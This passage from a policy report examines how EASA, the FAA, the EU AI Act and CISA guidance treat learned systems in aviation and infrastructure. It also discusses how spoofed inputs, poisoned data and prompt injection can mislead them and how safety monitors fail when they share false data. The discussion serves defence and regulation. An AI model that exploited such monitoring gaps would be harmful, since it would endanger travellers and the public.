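| FAA roadmap | Published plan, with no binding requirements | AI in aviation generally, starting with lower-risk uses | Sets no test that a system must pass |

NPA 2025-07 is the closest of these to becoming law, but it leaves out some of the riskiest systems. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, it excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. The proposal also covers only supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, where it finds patterns in unlabelled data. It leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later.

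If EASA adopted the proposal in this form, it would apply unevenly to the kinds of system that researchers have attacked or proposed as defences.

| System | Likely treatment under NPA 2025-07 |
|---|---|
| A learned flow planner that suggests reroutes | Covered, as Level 1 |
| A learned detector that warns controllers about suspicious ADS-B tracks | Covered, as Level 1 |
| A neural-network version of ACAS Xu | Probably excluded, because its failure could be catastrophic |
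| A controller trained by reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart | Excluded |

Exclusion leaves a system's developers with no general route to approval, but it doesn't make the system legal to use. They would need to agree requirements with the regulator case by case. Regulators can set these through a special condition, which adds requirements for a novel design. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* reproduces one that EASA drew up for machine learning in April 2022.

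Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the person responsible is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). For those operations, according to mefby, EASA suggests that a person could step in when the system raises an alert, or that a separate automated system could monitor it. Like the safety monitors in the previous section, both arrangements could fail if they relied on the same false positions as the AI.

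The joint standard is running late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December, with a meeting scheduled for 7 December. The group also plans a report in June 2027 on how the standard would need to change for reinforcement learning. The standard matters beyond Europe because the FAA's roadmap leaves much of the detail to industry standards.

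The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. A regulator can test a fixed model before approving it, but a model that keeps changing could become unsafe after approval. The FAA also wants to start with lower-risk uses and build on experience. It does not appear to have issued a detailed standard for trained models since, and in August 2026 Christensen and colleagues still described the guidance from both agencies as "initial".

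### Whether flow-planning tools are covered

In Europe, rules on AI trustworthiness will cover air traffic control if EASA completes its planned rulemaking. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for that work, lists the regulations on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing among those the agency intends to amend. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives flow management and conflict detection as examples of uses for AI.

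But NPA 2025-07 contains only general specifications. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit them into the rules for each part of aviation, but does not appear to have published it. In the meantime, existing rules apply, including the EU's scheme for approving ground equipment, which EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) would update. That scheme requires an EASA certificate for equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft. For flow-planning tools, a statement of compliance from the air traffic provider or an approved manufacturer is generally enough.

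The FAA, by contrast, both runs US air traffic control and oversees its safety. It assesses the risks of a tool like SMART through its own safety management process, rather than issuing a certificate as it would for an airliner. This is partly why lawmakers have had to ask for SMART's test results. A certificate would show that a body outside the project had reviewed the results, though it wouldn't necessarily make them public.

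SMART might need formal qualification if it were judged by EASA's approach. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If people rely on the outputs in safety-related work without such a check, EASA said, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Several groups review SMART's suggestions, but their reviews might not count as independent because they may rely on the same data as the tool.

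### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate requirements for accidents and attacks. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and they must resist outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI, covers the same attacks.

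An adversarial perturbation is an input designed to make a model err, but that description fits invented traffic poorly. When the controller in the Cologne simulation gave a green light to a long queue of fake vehicles, it responded correctly to the data it received. The broader duty to protect against exploited vulnerabilities might still apply, but a developer could argue that the vulnerability was in the vehicles' messages, which another company had designed. The final standard could prevent that argument by explicitly covering false sensor data.

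The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. As passed in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Software that controls voltage might well qualify, because the wrong voltage can damage equipment. A traffic-light controller is a harder case, because if separate hardware prevents conflicting green lights, the controller's developer could argue that a failure causes only delay. Regulators might reply that long delays can endanger people by holding up ambulances.

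Air traffic isn't on that list, and the Act largely leaves civil aviation to the aviation regulator. Under Article 108, lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write certain aviation rules, which is why EASA proposed NPA 2025-07. So Article 15 will apply to the makers of some traffic-light and power-grid software, but for now not directly to the makers of air traffic tools.

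That won't happen soon, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses, including infrastructure, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, will start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. A grid operator that installs a learned controller in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the evidence it would need for one installed in 2028. The delay does give standards bodies time to finish documents like prEN 18282, without which companies would have to guess how much protection is enough.

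### Advice for power plants, pipelines and factories

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for operators of other infrastructure. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical machinery, such as pumps, turbines and assembly lines. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't certify anything.

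The agencies recommend that operators understand the risks of AI, check whether a particular use justifies them, test and govern the system, and keep people involved and fail-safes in place. They discuss deliberate manipulation, including poisoned data and prompt injection, and models that become less accurate as conditions change. They also advise strongly against letting language models make safety decisions.

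One of their more practical suggestions is to send data out of the control network to the AI instead of letting the AI reach into the network. An attacker who takes over the AI then can't use it to send commands straight to a turbine. But false meter readings can still reach the AI along with genuine ones, and a person who trusts the AI can act on its bad advice. An operator would also need a source of readings that the attacker couldn't change, which is difficult to add after a plant is built.

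### Separate teams for accidents and attacks

Aviation has traditionally handled safety and security through separate processes. Safety engineers estimate how often equipment will fail and with what consequences, while security engineers consider who might attack and how. The EU has separate information security rules for aviation organisations, known as Part-IS, which are based on two regulations. According to EASA, the second began to apply in February 2026. EUROCAE is also keeping its report on AI security separate from its main standard.

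This division has advantages. The two jobs need different skills, and security staff may have to respond to a new threat within days, while changing an approved safety function can take months or years. But an attack on a model's inputs could end up being neither team's responsibility. Suppose a spoofer moves an aircraft's reported position by half a mile, and a learned controller orders a dangerous turn. The security team may find nothing to repair because nobody broke into the software, and the safety team may find nothing because no part failed and the model passed its tests with genuine data. TCAS manufacturers reasoned similarly about forged replies, since their equipment met the standard.

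EASA seems to be moving towards assessing safety and security together. Its September paper puts robustness testing under AI assurance and cyber threats mainly under monitoring after deployment, and it doesn't specify what kind of attacker a model must withstand. Proposed Issue 03, as mefby describes it, puts safety and security assessments in the same opening stage, which developers must complete in full for every application. That would at least make it harder for the safety and security teams to each assume that the other had dealt with false inputs.

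Combining the two assessments in one number is more difficult. According to 120magl, NPA 2025-07 defines an "extremely improbable" hazard as one that occurs less than once in a billion hours. If r is the hourly rate of accidental failures, a is the hourly rate of attacks and q is the share of attacks that cause the hazard, then the total rate is

r + aq.

Suppose accidental failures cause a hazard once in a billion hours, attacks occur once in a million hours, and 1% of attacks succeed. Attacks then cause the hazard once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as accidental failures do. A safety case based only on accidental failures would omit most of the risk.

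Nobody can predict attack rates the way engineers predict when a part will wear out. Spoofing over the Persian Gulf jumped in early 2026, so a certificate that relied on January's rate would have been badly out of date by March.

Regulators could avoid the problem by assuming that an attack will happen and setting a limit on q. Developers would then have to show what the model does with specified false data, and how often the rest of the system prevents harm. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA took a similar approach to accidental stabiliser failures. Safety and security teams could still work separately under such a rule, as long as one of them had to run the test on the complete system.

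### Could strict rules keep out useful systems?

TCAS would be a difficult case for a regulator that demanded proof of safety under attack. Forged transponder replies can still fool it, but keeping it off airliners until someone solved that problem would probably have led to many deaths.

Under an EASA proposal called "net safety benefit", an AI system that clearly makes flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. mefby reports that an EASA board would judge each case, and that the reduction wouldn't apply to the most catastrophic failures.

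Whether this is wise depends on whether the calculation includes attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain kind of accident happens 10 times per billion flight hours, and that a new system cuts this to 4 but allows attacks that cause another 2. The total falls to 6, so the system is worth having. If attacks become three times as common, the total returns to 10 and the benefit disappears. A regulator that left out attacks would still count 6 fewer accidents per billion flight hours. It would be safer to include attacks from the start and review the discount whenever interference increases.

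The argument is also weaker for systems whose main purpose is efficiency. SMART is meant to cut delays, and a learned controller that fits more aircraft into the same airspace would mostly add capacity. These benefits don't offset a new collision risk the way TCAS's record does.

Some pilots would prefer a stricter rule. The European Cockpit Association considers "black box" AI systems unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Software that people can read is easier to investigate after an accident, but banning opaque models would leave the problem of false inputs largely unsolved, because false inputs can also mislead hand-written systems such as TCAS.

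EASA's guidance may offer a cheaper way to get evidence, because it would let developers collect data from trials it calls "shadow operations". Developers could run two copies of the system, one on genuine data and one on falsified data, and compare their decisions. Because neither copy could affect an aircraft, they could try attacks that would be too dangerous to test on real flights. They would still need simulators to find out whether controllers and pilots would notice the bad decisions in time, and how they would respond.
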